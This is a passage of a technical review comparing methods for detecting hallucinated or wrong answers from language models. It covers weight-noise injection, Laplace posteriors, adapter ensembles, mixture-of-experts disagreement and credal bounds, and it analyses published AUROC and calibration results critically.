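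Even with ε fixed, the model samples its tokens at random, so the answers vary for two reasons. Liu and colleagues call the variation from ε epistemic and the variation from token sampling aleatoric. Their score is the entropy of the resulting answers, which estimates predictive entropy rather than mutual information. Because each version gives only one answer, the score cannot separate disagreement between versions from uncertainty within them.

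### Gains on mathematics and trivia

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 13 billion weights, drawing ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. The noise raised the AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by 0.0002 to 0.019 on TriviaQA. With semantic entropy as the score, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.757 to 0.772.

The TriviaQA results matter more for confabulation, because answering trivia questions requires facts that the model may lack. A wrong answer on GSM8K usually comes from a mistake in reasoning. GSM8K solutions are also much longer, so a small offset has many chances to change a step, which may explain why the noise helps more on GSM8K. An improvement from 0.757 to 0.772 is small in practice. Interpolation between the results of the simulation by Yona and colleagues implies that a model would still have to withhold about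 40 percent of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, only two or three percentage points fewer than at 0.757.

Liu and colleagues also measured answer entropy separately for each source of randomness and found a correlation of 0.58 between the two, so each accounts for about a third of the variance in the other. This may mean that combining them would help, or only that entropy estimated from a few answers is noisy. If chance made up 42 percent of the variance in each estimate, the correlation would be 0.58 even if both measured exactly the same thing. To separate these explanations, the 0.58 should be compared with the correlation between entropies from two separate batches of ordinary samples.

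A low temperature may also make the noise look more useful than it is. If a model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.98 and another date 0.02, ten samples at a temperature of 1 will include the second date about 18 percent of the time. At 0.5, the odds of 49 to 1 become 2,401 to 1, and ten samples will include the second date only 0.4 percent of the time. Noise can restore some of the variation that the low temperature removed, but so can raising the temperature.

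Liu and colleagues' experiments with other temperatures matter because the noise might only replace lost randomness. To show that it does more, sampling with noise has to beat ordinary sampling at the best temperature for ordinary sampling. A gain at each temperature separately is weaker evidence, especially since Liu and colleagues tuned the size of the noise on validation data. A fair comparison would tune the temperature of ordinary sampling in the same way.

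### Comparing the noise with a posterior

Researchers perturbed trained networks before applying the method to language models. In *PEP*, Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, to every weight of trained image classifiers and averaged the predictions. They describe this as perhaps the simplest possible Laplace approximation. They chose the σ that maximized the likelihood of validation data, without computing any curvature. With five perturbed versions of InceptionV3, the likelihood peaked at σ = 0.00185 and fell steeply at larger values.

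For small σ, they show that the gain in log-likelihood is approximately

gain ≈ (σ²/2) · [ΔL + tr F]

Here ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of the validation log-likelihood with respect to each weight, and tr F is the sum of the squared gradients over the validation examples. Near a peak, ΔL is usually negative and tr F is never negative, so the two should roughly cancel if the trained weights also suit the validation data. The gain is larger if the network has overfitted. The best σ therefore reflects how much averaging corrects an overfitted model. The public language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested were already close to calibrated on ordinary text, so choosing σ this way might add almost no noise to them.

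Noise Injection is further from a posterior than PEP. Its noise is uniform between 0 and α, so it has a mean of α/2 and a mean square of α²/3. Three quarters of that mean square comes from a constant shift that every version shares, and a quarter comes from variation between versions. A Laplace approximation, in contrast, is centered on the trained weights. Noise Injection also uses the same ε in several layers, which makes their biases perfectly correlated, although nothing in the training data implies such a correlation.

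Like dropout, this noise does not narrow as the training data grow. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, and α does not depend on the amount of evidence in the training text either. Tuning α on validation data does not solve this, because the value that gives the best detection may not match the width of the posterior. Shi and colleagues also set the width of their noise by convention.

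For AUROC, the relative size of the noise in different directions of weight space matters more than its overall size. Suppose the answers to two questions are equally sensitive to the weights but depend on different directions. The training data contribute a curvature of 10,000 along the first direction and none along the second. With a prior precision of 1, a Laplace approximation gives the first question a logit variance of 1/10,001 and the second a variance of 1. Noise of equal size in all directions gives both the same variance, so it can measure how sensitive an answer is to the weights, but not whether the data determined those weights.

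Liu and colleagues call their noise distribution a surrogate and do not derive it from the training data. They also tried Gaussian noise, zero-mean noise, noise in the attention layers and separate noise for each layer. Zero-mean noise removes the constant shift, and separate noise removes the artificial correlation between layers. But none of these designs uses the curvature of the training loss, so comparing them can show which noise detects errors best but not whether any of it resembles the posterior. It is also unclear which model some of these experiments used. Two tables name a model with 7 billion weights, but their baseline score of 67.55 matches the main result for the model with 13 billion.

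### Robustness as an alternative explanation

Liu and colleagues treat answers that stay coherent under perturbation as evidence that the model has learned the correct response, and in an appendix they refer to stochastic robustness. This justification does not require a posterior. If invented answers have weaker support in the network than well-learned ones, almost any moderate perturbation could help detect them, whether or not it represents plausible alternative weights.

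Other detectors use robustness directly. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) takes the hidden state from which the model produced a token and moves it in the direction that makes this token less likely, in several steps of increasing size. It recomputes the token probabilities after each step, and a trained classifier uses measurements of the changes to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. These perturbations are chosen adversarially, so they are not draws from a posterior.

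*Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable an answer is across several random forward passes and combines this with the uncertainty of the output. On three question-answering benchmarks, the combination detected hallucinations better than methods based on output uncertainty alone, with larger gains on hallucinations constructed to be difficult. This supports using stability as a signal, but stability does not distinguish a robust answer from one that is consistent across the posterior.

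Experiments on accuracy show that gains seen after perturbing a model's weights may not come from the perturbation. *Neural Thickets* (2026) added Gaussian noise to all of a model's weights, tested many of the resulting models on a small set of examples, and combined the best ones by voting. The large gains in accuracy seemed to show that specialized models lie close to the pretrained one. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains but found that they do not require changing the weights.

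Dufour and colleagues add a random number to each vocabulary token's logit and keep these numbers fixed across all answers from one version of the model. The unperturbed 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model solved 63.3 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500. Noise in all the weights raised this to 74.7 percent, and noise in the logits alone raised it to 81.3 percent. Ordinary sampling with a majority vote, which does not select good versions, reached 77.7 percent. With equal budgets, the two kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three.

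A fixed logit bias contains no information about what the training data left undetermined. If two tokens have logits that differ by g, and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the bias reverses their order with probability

Φ( −g / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With σ = 1, this is 24 percent for a difference of 1 and 0.2 percent for a difference of 4. The result depends only on the difference, which the token probabilities of a single model already show. Noise inside the network can do more, because its effect on the logits may vary with the question even when the probabilities are the same.

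Dufour and colleagues also tested how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of weight noise on the logits. At the noise scale used in their experiments, the approximation reproduced 89.7 percent of the changes in the most likely token. This fell to 25.3 percent when the noise was six times larger. The effect of small noise therefore depends mostly on the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, as in linearized Laplace prediction. But without the curvature of the training loss, those derivatives measure how sensitive the logits are to the weights, not whether the model lacked evidence in training.

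These experiments did not measure whether noise detects wrong answers, and they used models with at most 7 billion weights, but they do suggest two controls for Noise Injection. The first is to add noise to the logits, which would show whether perturbing internal layers adds any information beyond the token probabilities. The second is to shape the noise by the curvature of the pretraining loss while keeping its overall size the same, which would test the Bayesian explanation. If shaped noise detected errors no better than equal noise in all directions, robustness would be the simpler explanation. The second control would require curvature estimates like the EK-FAC ones used in research on training-data influence.

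For now, robustness explains the published gains at least as well as a posterior does. It also fits the larger gains on GSM8K. A correct ten-step solution can be fragile because an error in any step changes the result, even if the training data firmly established every rule it uses. If the problems a model gets wrong tend to need more steps, adding noise will detect some of those errors without measuring any gap in the model's knowledge.

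### Disagreement among a model's own experts

Mixture-of-experts models might not need added noise, because they already contain components that might disagree. Each layer has many small networks called experts. A router weights the experts for each token, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs of the few experts with the highest weights. The August 2026 paper *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* treats differences among these outputs as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, by analogy with an ensemble.

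Its detector, InnerExpert, averages the cosine similarity between the outputs of each pair of active experts, using the router's weights, and treats low similarity as disagreement. It also measures the entropy of the router's choices and how evenly the model has used its experts so far. It combines these signals with others based on hidden states and attention, which are available in any language model. A trained classifier then scores each token, and the answer's score is the highest token score.

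The analogy between experts and members of an ensemble is weak. Each member of an ensemble learns to give a complete prediction, so different predictions conflict. Experts learn together to contribute parts of a sum. If one contributes information about the day and another about the month, their outputs can differ greatly even when the answer is correct. According to an appendix to the paper, language models do not admit a posterior over their parameters, and the expert signals are empirical proxies. The support for using them as proxies comes from earlier work on image segmentation, where disagreement between experts tracked epistemic uncertainty.

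The experiments used OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights, and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion. The researchers trained the classifier on questions about news from 2024 and 2025, and another language model labeled the answers. The table shows the average AUROC for whole answers on five datasets, and the time needed to generate and score 100 tokens. HaluNet is a trained detector that uses token probabilities and hidden states but no expert signals.

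| Method | AUROC, Gemma 4 | AUROC, OLMoE | Seconds, Gemma 4 | Seconds, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity alone | 0.717 | 0.397 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Hidden-state score alone | 0.722 | 0.817 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| HaluNet | 0.901 | 0.851 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| InnerExpert | 0.912 | 0.882 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.707 | 0.784 | 19.3 | 6.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.584 | 0.770 | 21.9 | 6.7 |

InnerExpert has the highest average on both models. It takes about half as long as the sampling methods but between two and three times as long as HaluNet, which has nearly as high an average without using the experts. Generating the text without a detector takes 3.8 seconds on Gemma 4 and 1.1 seconds on OLMoE. InnerExpert can also locate errors within an answer, though less reliably. Its best classifier had an average AUROC for individual tokens of 0.75 on Gemma 4 and 0.76 on OLMoE.

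Expert similarity is the signal closest to ensemble disagreement, but on its own it gives little support to the epistemic interpretation. Wrong answers came with more disagreement in one model and less in the other, so the AUROC was above 0.5 on one and below 0.5 on the other. Router entropy also reversed direction, with an AUROC of 0.33 on Gemma 4 and 0.57 on OLMoE. A trained classifier can learn which direction applies to each model, but it is then using the experts' outputs as a probe would, which can work even if those outputs don't represent uncertainty.

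Some of InnerExpert's success may also come from recognizing whether a prompt contains evidence. In the training data, each model answered every question once with a passage of evidence and once without. Gemma 4 hallucinated in 85.4 percent of the answers without evidence and 13.3 percent of those with it. A detector that recognized only whether the prompt contained evidence would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on these answers. The 2026 news questions used for testing had the same two forms, and InnerExpert's AUROC on them was 0.94. The OLMoE averages are also imprecise, because three of the five test sets contained only 19 to 22 correct answers.

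Making the router uncertain is closer to a Bayesian method. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) places a probability distribution over the choice of experts by adding randomness to the router's weights, its logits or the final selection. On a model with 3 billion weights, this improved calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Only the versions with random router weights are weight-space methods, and sampling those weights changes which experts the model uses but leaves the knowledge stored in each expert unchanged.

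## Which method detects wrong answers better on the same questions?

The August 2026 paper by Manchingal and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing weight-space methods with repeated sampling. They scored Laplace posteriors, an adapter ensemble, ordinary entropy and semantic entropy on the same questions, and also tested their own rule for when a model should commit to an answer.

### The design

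The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage. TriviaQA appears twice, once with a supporting passage and once "closed-book", where the model has to supply the fact itself. The closed-book version comes closest to a test of confabulation. These three open-ended settings had 250 questions each, and the four-option multiple-choice sets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, had 500 each.

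The methods differ in whose answers they judge and in how much of an answer they read.

| Score | Answers it judges | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | Original model | First token |
| Semantic entropy | Original model | 16 sampled answers |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored or diagonal | One fine-tuned adapter | First token, averaged over 20 draws of the weights |
| Ensemble entropy and mutual information | Five fine-tuned adapters together | First token, under each adapter |
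| Credal bound | Five fine-tuned adapters together | Whole answers, grouped by meaning (first token for four-option questions) |

Both Laplace versions start from the first of the five adapters and estimate the curvature from 200 training examples. An earlier version of the work fixed the prior precision at 1, which made the noise 25 to 45 times as large as the adapter weights, and the sampled models gave nearly uniform predictions. Manchingal and colleagues could not choose the prior by marginal likelihood either, because 200 examples leave most adapter directions without curvature. They instead set the precision so that noise in those directions is about as large as the weights.

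The credal bound is their own score. It takes its name from credal sets, which represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of an average. The bound is the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the answer, so the suspicion score is

score = 1 − minₘ pₘ(answer)

Suppose the five adapters give "3 July" probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.35. The average is 0.76, but the lowest is 0.35, so the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If all five gave it 0.75, the average would be nearly the same, but the score would be only 0.25. A low probability from a single adapter is therefore enough to make an answer suspect. The score doesn't measure only disagreement between adapters, because if every adapter splits its probability evenly between two dates, they all agree and the score is still 0.50.

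### Results for Gemma

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with Gemma.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, closed-book | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by entailment | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by vector similarity | 0.646 | 0.736 | 0.722 | 0.668 | 0.633 |
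| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.792 | 0.931 | 0.819 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0.815 |
| Credal bound | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.942 | 0.830 |

On closed-book TriviaQA, the credal bound's AUROC is about 0.10 higher than plain entropy's, and the Laplace posteriors' is about 0.06 higher. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, a model would have to withhold about 49 percent of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.729 and about 31 percent at 0.833, by interpolation in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. That would be a useful improvement, but the model would still withhold many correct answers.

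The ensemble got about 60 of the closed-book questions wrong (24 percent) and 190 right. With these counts, an AUROC of 0.8 has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly ±0.07, so the order of the Laplace and ensemble scores could easily change with another set of questions.

Semantic entropy does surprisingly badly. Even on closed-book questions, semantic entropy computed from 16 extra answers detects errors no better than the original model's first-token entropy, which needs only one forward pass. The results near 0.53 on four-option questions are probably weak evidence about the method, since an entailment model has no good way to judge whether the answer "A" entails the answer "B".

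When the model has a supporting passage for TriviaQA, five of the eight detection scores are within 0.005 of one another, but the calibration of those five methods differs widely. The ECE is 0.042 for the credal method and 0.045 for the ensemble, but 0.241 for the original model, 0.435 for the Kronecker-factored posterior and 0.470 for the diagonal one. The posteriors were mostly underconfident. At least 72 percent of their answers were right, so overconfidence can add at most 0.28 to their ECE. Sampling the weights therefore changed the model's confidence greatly without making wrong answers easier to detect.

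### Reading whole answers

The credal bound's lead on open-ended questions may come mostly from using whole answers and grouping them by meaning, rather than from taking the lowest probability. The other adapter-based scores in the comparison use only the first token.

Manchingal and colleagues also computed the bound from the first token alone. This lowered Gemma's AUROC on closed-book TriviaQA from 0.833 to 0.706, the same as mutual information and well below ensemble entropy (0.777). Qwen's fell from 0.783 to 0.536, barely better than chance. When the models were given a passage, AUROC on TriviaQA fell by about 0.11 for all three.

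Testing whether the lowest probability is a good score would require comparing it with the average probability the five adapters give to the same whole answer, which the paper does not do. In its tests of corrupted inputs, which computed several statistics from the same first-token probabilities, the bound had no consistent advantage. The safer conclusion is that a detector for open-ended answers should use tokens beyond the first.

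### No single fine-tuned adapter for comparison

The comparison between the weight-space methods and the rest has a more serious problem. The adapters were fine-tuned on each task (or, for ARC-Challenge, on the similar OpenBookQA), whereas plain entropy and semantic entropy come from the original model. Any advantage of the adapter-based scores could therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than from having several versions of the weights.

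Fine-tuning on short answers could easily make first-token entropy better at detecting wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, a model may begin its answer with "The" or "He was", so its first-token entropy partly measures uncertainty about phrasing. The fine-tuned model usually begins with the answer itself, so its first-token entropy is a better measure of uncertainty about the fact.

The comparison doesn't include a single fine-tuned adapter scored by its own entropy as a control. The Laplace rows come closest, because they use a single adapter's answers, but their entropy is averaged over 20 draws of its weights. On closed-book TriviaQA they detect errors about as well as the ensemble of five. The published figures don't show whether the gain over the original model's 0.729 comes from fine-tuning or from the posterior. If the 20 draws contributed little, the adapter's own entropy would score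 close to 0.79 and fine-tuning would explain the whole gain, whereas a score of 0.73 would mean that the gain came from the posterior.

Other evidence makes it less likely that the posterior contributes much. Noise Injection, which perturbs a model without fine-tuning it, raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by at most 0.019.

The methods also score different answers, and so different errors. On TriviaQA with a passage, the original model got 71 percent right among the 80 percent of answers with the lowest entropy. Even if all its other answers were right, its overall accuracy would be only 77 percent, compared with 83 percent for the ensemble. Fine-tuning evidently removed some errors, perhaps including answers in a format that the grading rule did not accept. Removing errors that were easy to detect could lower the fine-tuned model's AUROC even if its uncertainty had become more informative, and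 removing errors that were hard to detect could raise it without any improvement in the uncertainty.

A fair test would apply every method to the same set of answers, for instance those from one adapter. Semantic entropy would be computed from that adapter's samples, the Laplace posterior would be centered on the adapter, and the ensemble's other members would score its answers. The comparison would show what each method adds to the adapter's own token probabilities.

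### Llama and Qwen

For Llama and Qwen, Manchingal and colleagues compare the methods by accuracy on the answers that remain after withholding the fifth with the most suspect scores under each method. This measure depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the scores rank them, so the last row gives the ensemble's accuracy with nothing withheld.

| Score | Llama, CoQA | Llama, closed-book TriviaQA | Qwen, CoQA | Qwen, closed-book TriviaQA |
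|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 77.5% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 54.5% |
| Semantic entropy, entailment | 74.5% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 74.5% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble entropy | 84.0% | 85.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble mutual information | 81.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| Credal bound | 84.5% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Ensemble, nothing withheld | 75% | 77% | 74% | 56% |

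This comparison does not support the apparent advantage of Laplace posteriors over semantic entropy. On closed-book questions, semantic entropy leads by 2.5 points on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen. Even on Gemma, the two are almost equal by this measure, at 75.5 percent for Laplace and 75.0 percent for semantic entropy.

The three ensemble scores rank the same answers, so the differences between their results reflect how well they rank. A perfect ranking would raise Qwen's closed-book accuracy from 56 to 70 percent. Ensemble entropy raises it to 66 percent, the credal bound to 62 and mutual information to 59.5. The credal bound leads in the other three columns, by as little as 0.5 points.

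It also takes far more computing time. Generating the candidate answers takes 7 to 12 seconds per question on CoQA and closed-book TriviaQA, and having the adapters judge which ones mean the same thing takes another 5 to 12 seconds. Semantic entropy with 16 samples takes 2 to 3 seconds on the same hardware. Ensemble entropy, as tested, needs only one forward pass per adapter beyond producing the answer.

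### Why mutual information trails entropy on errors

Mutual information detects Gemma's errors less well than ensemble entropy on all five tasks, even though it is meant to isolate the uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge. The missing control cannot explain this difference, because both scores use the same adapters and are tested on the same answers.

The first token is probably part of the explanation. In a CoQA example from Manchingal and colleagues, Llama correctly answered a question about what families make for the festival of Diwali. All five adapters agreed on the answer, but three were more likely to begin it with "special" and two with "Special". Their probabilities for "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94. If we treat all other first tokens as a single outcome, the mutual information is 0.34 nats, half the 0.69 that two evenly matched, contradictory answers would produce.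 If we also ignore capitalization, it drops to 0.01 nats. Predictive entropy drops proportionally less, from 0.89 to 0.27 nats.

The results by task fit this explanation. On four-option questions, where the first token is the entire answer, mutual information trails entropy by only 0.003 and 0.019. On open-ended questions it trails by 0.06 to 0.08.

Shared ignorance may also explain some of the gap, as in the first section's example of evenly spread birthdays. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* gives a similar example of a model that cannot compute the square root of 123,456,789, which should show high aleatoric uncertainty even though the question has a definite answer.

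An experiment without fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) runs a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights forty times per question, using random masks to disturb its attention. The entropy of the averaged prediction ranked questions almost exactly as the entropy of a single undisturbed pass did, with rank correlations of 0.967 to 0.995. On two tasks with a supplied text, raw mutual information was not reliably better than single-pass entropy, but a version weighted by meaning was better on both, by 0.046 and 0.093 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the weighted version did not detect a kind of error that entropy always misses. When both scores flagged the same number of answers on one task, each caught about the same number of errors that the other missed.

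### Corrupted inputs

Mutual information looks better when the task is to recognize a corrupted prompt. Manchingal and colleagues replaced or altered the passage that supports the answer, left the question unchanged, and measured how well each score separated these prompts from intact ones. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Gemma, CoQA | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, CoQA | Qwen, TriviaQA |
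|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.739 | 0.568 | 0.669 | 0.717 | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.830 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.749 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Credal bound | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.844 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

Mutual information beats ensemble entropy in five of the six columns, usually by a small margin. The credal bound scores highest on Gemma, but on Llama's TriviaQA prompts both Laplace posteriors and semantic entropy outperform it. On Gemma, the posteriors score about 0.83 on CoQA and 0.69 on TriviaQA, close to ensemble entropy's scores.

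The adapters were fine-tuned on passages that supported the answers, so a passage that doesn't match the question is unlike their training data. Disagreement had the same advantage when Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to an English-German translation system. Closed-book questions about unknown facts rarely differ from the training data in such an obvious way.

Recognizing a corrupted prompt is also different from detecting a wrong answer. The two tasks are nearly the same on CoQA, where corrupting the passage lowers the ensemble's accuracy from between 74 and 78 percent to between 12 and 14 percent. On TriviaQA, the models can often answer without the passage and still get 56 to 67 percent right when it is corrupted, so a detector that flagged every corrupted prompt would mostly flag correct answers.

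For closed-book TriviaQA, the corruption replaces the question itself. Plain entropy is at chance, at 0.495 on Gemma, while the Laplace posteriors reach 0.60 and the three ensemble scores reach about 0.70. These results are hard to interpret because the replacement question may be just as answerable as the original.

### BatchEnsemble

An earlier study included a control closer to the one that is missing. Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, wanted an ensemble that fits on one graphics processor. They adapted BatchEnsemble, which gives each member i two vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, and multiplies the shared weights entry by entry:

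Wᵢ = (W + BA) ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The members share a single LoRA correction BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each member adds vectors totaling 8,192 numbers, an eighth of what a separate rank-8 adapter needs. The vectors start random with a mean of 1, because values near zero would erase what the model learned in pretraining.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and compared four-member versions of BatchEnsemble with four separate LoRA adapters and with four samples from one fine-tuned model. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from the entropy of the predictions and the average entropy of the members, both for the first token and averaged over the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the best of five types of classifier. The factual test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

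| Method | Errors detected correctly, factual | Model's own accuracy on MMLU | "I don't know" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 68.0% | 56.7% | 97.8% |
| BatchEnsemble with noise in training | 66.9% | 53.2% | 96.5% |
| Four LoRA adapters | 73.9% | 44.6% | 92.5% |
| Four samples from one model | 69.6% | 56.3% | 92.1% |

In the factual test, each answer is a single letter. Repeated samples from one set of weights come from the same distribution over letters, so the sampling row is roughly the entropy of one fine-tuned model. Sampling did slightly better than BatchEnsemble, but the difference is within the margin of error for about a thousand test answers. The variation among BatchEnsemble's members therefore didn't measurably improve detection on these questions.

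The separate LoRA adapters scored highest, but their accuracy was almost 12 points below the single model's, a gap Arteaga and colleagues attribute to strong weight decay. The adapters were therefore judged on a different and larger set of errors. Labeling every answer wrong would have been correct 55 percent of the time for the adapters, and labeling every answer right would have been correct 56 percent of the time for the single model. The adapters beat their baseline by 18 points, and the single model beat its baseline by 13. This is some evidence for the ensemble, but few people would accept a much less accurate model to get better error detection.

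The 97.8 percent comes from a test that contained only unanswerable questions about a passage. The models were supposed to respond "I don't know", and any other response counted as a hallucination, so a user could spot a hallucination by reading the response. The test also does not measure how often the detector would flag a correct answer, because it contained no answerable questions.

Arteaga and colleagues tried adding mutual information to the classifiers' inputs but dropped it because performance fell. This is weaker evidence against using disagreement than it seems, since mutual information is the difference between two inputs the classifiers already had, and leaving it out removed no information.

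### Five adapters that detect nothing

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable result for ensembles in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. They trained five adapters on the TriviaQA training questions, took the most likely answer from each, and computed the semantic entropy of the five answers. They compared this with five random samples from fixed weights and with answers to five paraphrases of the question.

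| Source of variation | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five adapters | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Five random samples | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |
| Five paraphrases | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |

On trivia, disagreement among the adapters was no better than chance, whereas in the comparison by Manchingal and colleagues, even first-token mutual information reached 0.706 on Gemma. The adapters used by Taparia and colleagues differed only in their random seeds. Five such adapters may give the same most likely answer to nearly every question, in which case nearly every score is zero and the AUROC is close to 0.5. If the adapters disagree on a share d_w of the wrong answers and d_r of the right ones, and we count only whether they disagree, then

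AUROC = 0.5 + (d_w − d_r)/2

Even disagreement on 10 percent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would give just 0.55.

Manchingal and colleagues deliberately trained more varied adapters and compared their probabilities, which can differ even when all the adapters prefer the same answer. Either choice could explain the better result. They did not train adapters that differ only by random seed, so their data don't show how much the variety mattered. Still, the chance-level result suggests that training five adapters with the same recipe may not produce disagreement that helps detect wrong answers.

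### Weight-space methods and probes

No published study seems to have tested a Laplace or variational posterior and a trained probe on the same confabulated answers. The comparison by Manchingal and colleagues includes no probe, and the benchmark by Li and colleagues includes no weight-space method. Papers on new Bayesian adapters still focus on calibration. For example, *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) mainly reports accuracy, ECE and negative log-likelihood. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement outperformed a probe, but the task was to predict divergence from a stronger model on ordinary text.

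First-token entropy allows an indirect comparison, because some probe studies also use it as a baseline. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) collected six answers to each question and trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether none of the six would contain the correct answer. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of first-token entropy by 0.15 for a Llama model and 0.11 for a Gemma model. For a Qwen model, both scored 0.88. The Llama and Gemma gains are about as large as the credal bound's 0.10 lead over plain entropy on closed-book TriviaQA. However, the questions and labels differ, and the credal bound's lead includes the effect of fine-tuning.

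Comparisons of probes with sampling are also inconclusive. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that neither semantic entropy nor either of two kinds of probe was consistently best across models and datasets. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that probes clearly outperformed sampling methods on the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark, where sampling was close to chance. HaluEval supplies wrong answers written in advance, which may put sampling at a disadvantage, because variation in a model's own answers does not necessarily indicate whether someone else's answer is wrong. A small neural network was at most 0.01 better than a linear probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so a linear probe would be an adequate comparison in a direct test.

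Such a test should also combine the methods. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, adding the probe to first-token entropy raised the AUROC for the Qwen model by 0.07, although neither alone was better than the other. Disagreement between versions of the weights could likewise be worth computing if it caught errors that a probe and a single model's token probabilities both miss.

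## When does disagreement between models fail as a sign of ignorance?

Versions of a model can disagree because a question has several right answers, which causes false alarms. They can also agree on a wrong answer, leaving no disagreement to flag the error. Combining disagreement with a probe or with token probabilities does not remove either weakness.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

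Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy and mutual information do well on the usual benchmarks. They compare a model's distribution over answers, p, with the true distribution, p*, and split the model's expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first part is the irreducible loss. The second, which they call epistemic uncertainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. Many authors use that name for mutual information, so "distribution error" is clearer here.

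If a question has one correct answer, H(p*) is zero and the distribution error is −ln p(correct answer). High entropy then guarantees a high distribution error. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 0.80. The distribution error is therefore at least −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats, whichever answer is correct.

The guarantee for low entropy is weaker. If the entropy is at most 0.056 nats, one answer has a probability of at least 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the correct one has at most 0.01, which means a loss of at least 4.6 nats. A model with a low average loss cannot make many errors of that size. If the average loss is L and the model is this confident on a share s of the questions, then

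share of confident answers that are wrong ≤ L / (4.6 · s)

If the average loss is 0.5 nats and 80 percent of the answers are confident, at most 14 percent of the confident answers are wrong. If the average loss is 2 nats, the limit rises to 54 percent, which is too high to give much assurance. The average loss is likely to be high on questions about obscure facts, where confabulation is most likely, so low entropy gives a weaker guarantee of correctness on those questions.

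Both results also hold for ensembles. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy and a high distribution error. Low mutual information is a good sign only if the individual versions are accurate on average.

### Several right answers

These guarantees fail when a question has more than one correct answer. One of the test questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Suppose three versions of a model are each certain of a different one. Their mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three versions. A detector based on mutual information would therefore flag this question as strongly as it can, even though every version answers correctly. The average of the three versions gives each answer a probability of one third, so the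 distribution error is zero if the three answers are in truth equally likely.

Mutual information is still meaningful in this case. Each version fails to account for the other two possible answers, and more data would make the versions agree. But that doesn't help a user tell whether an answer is false.

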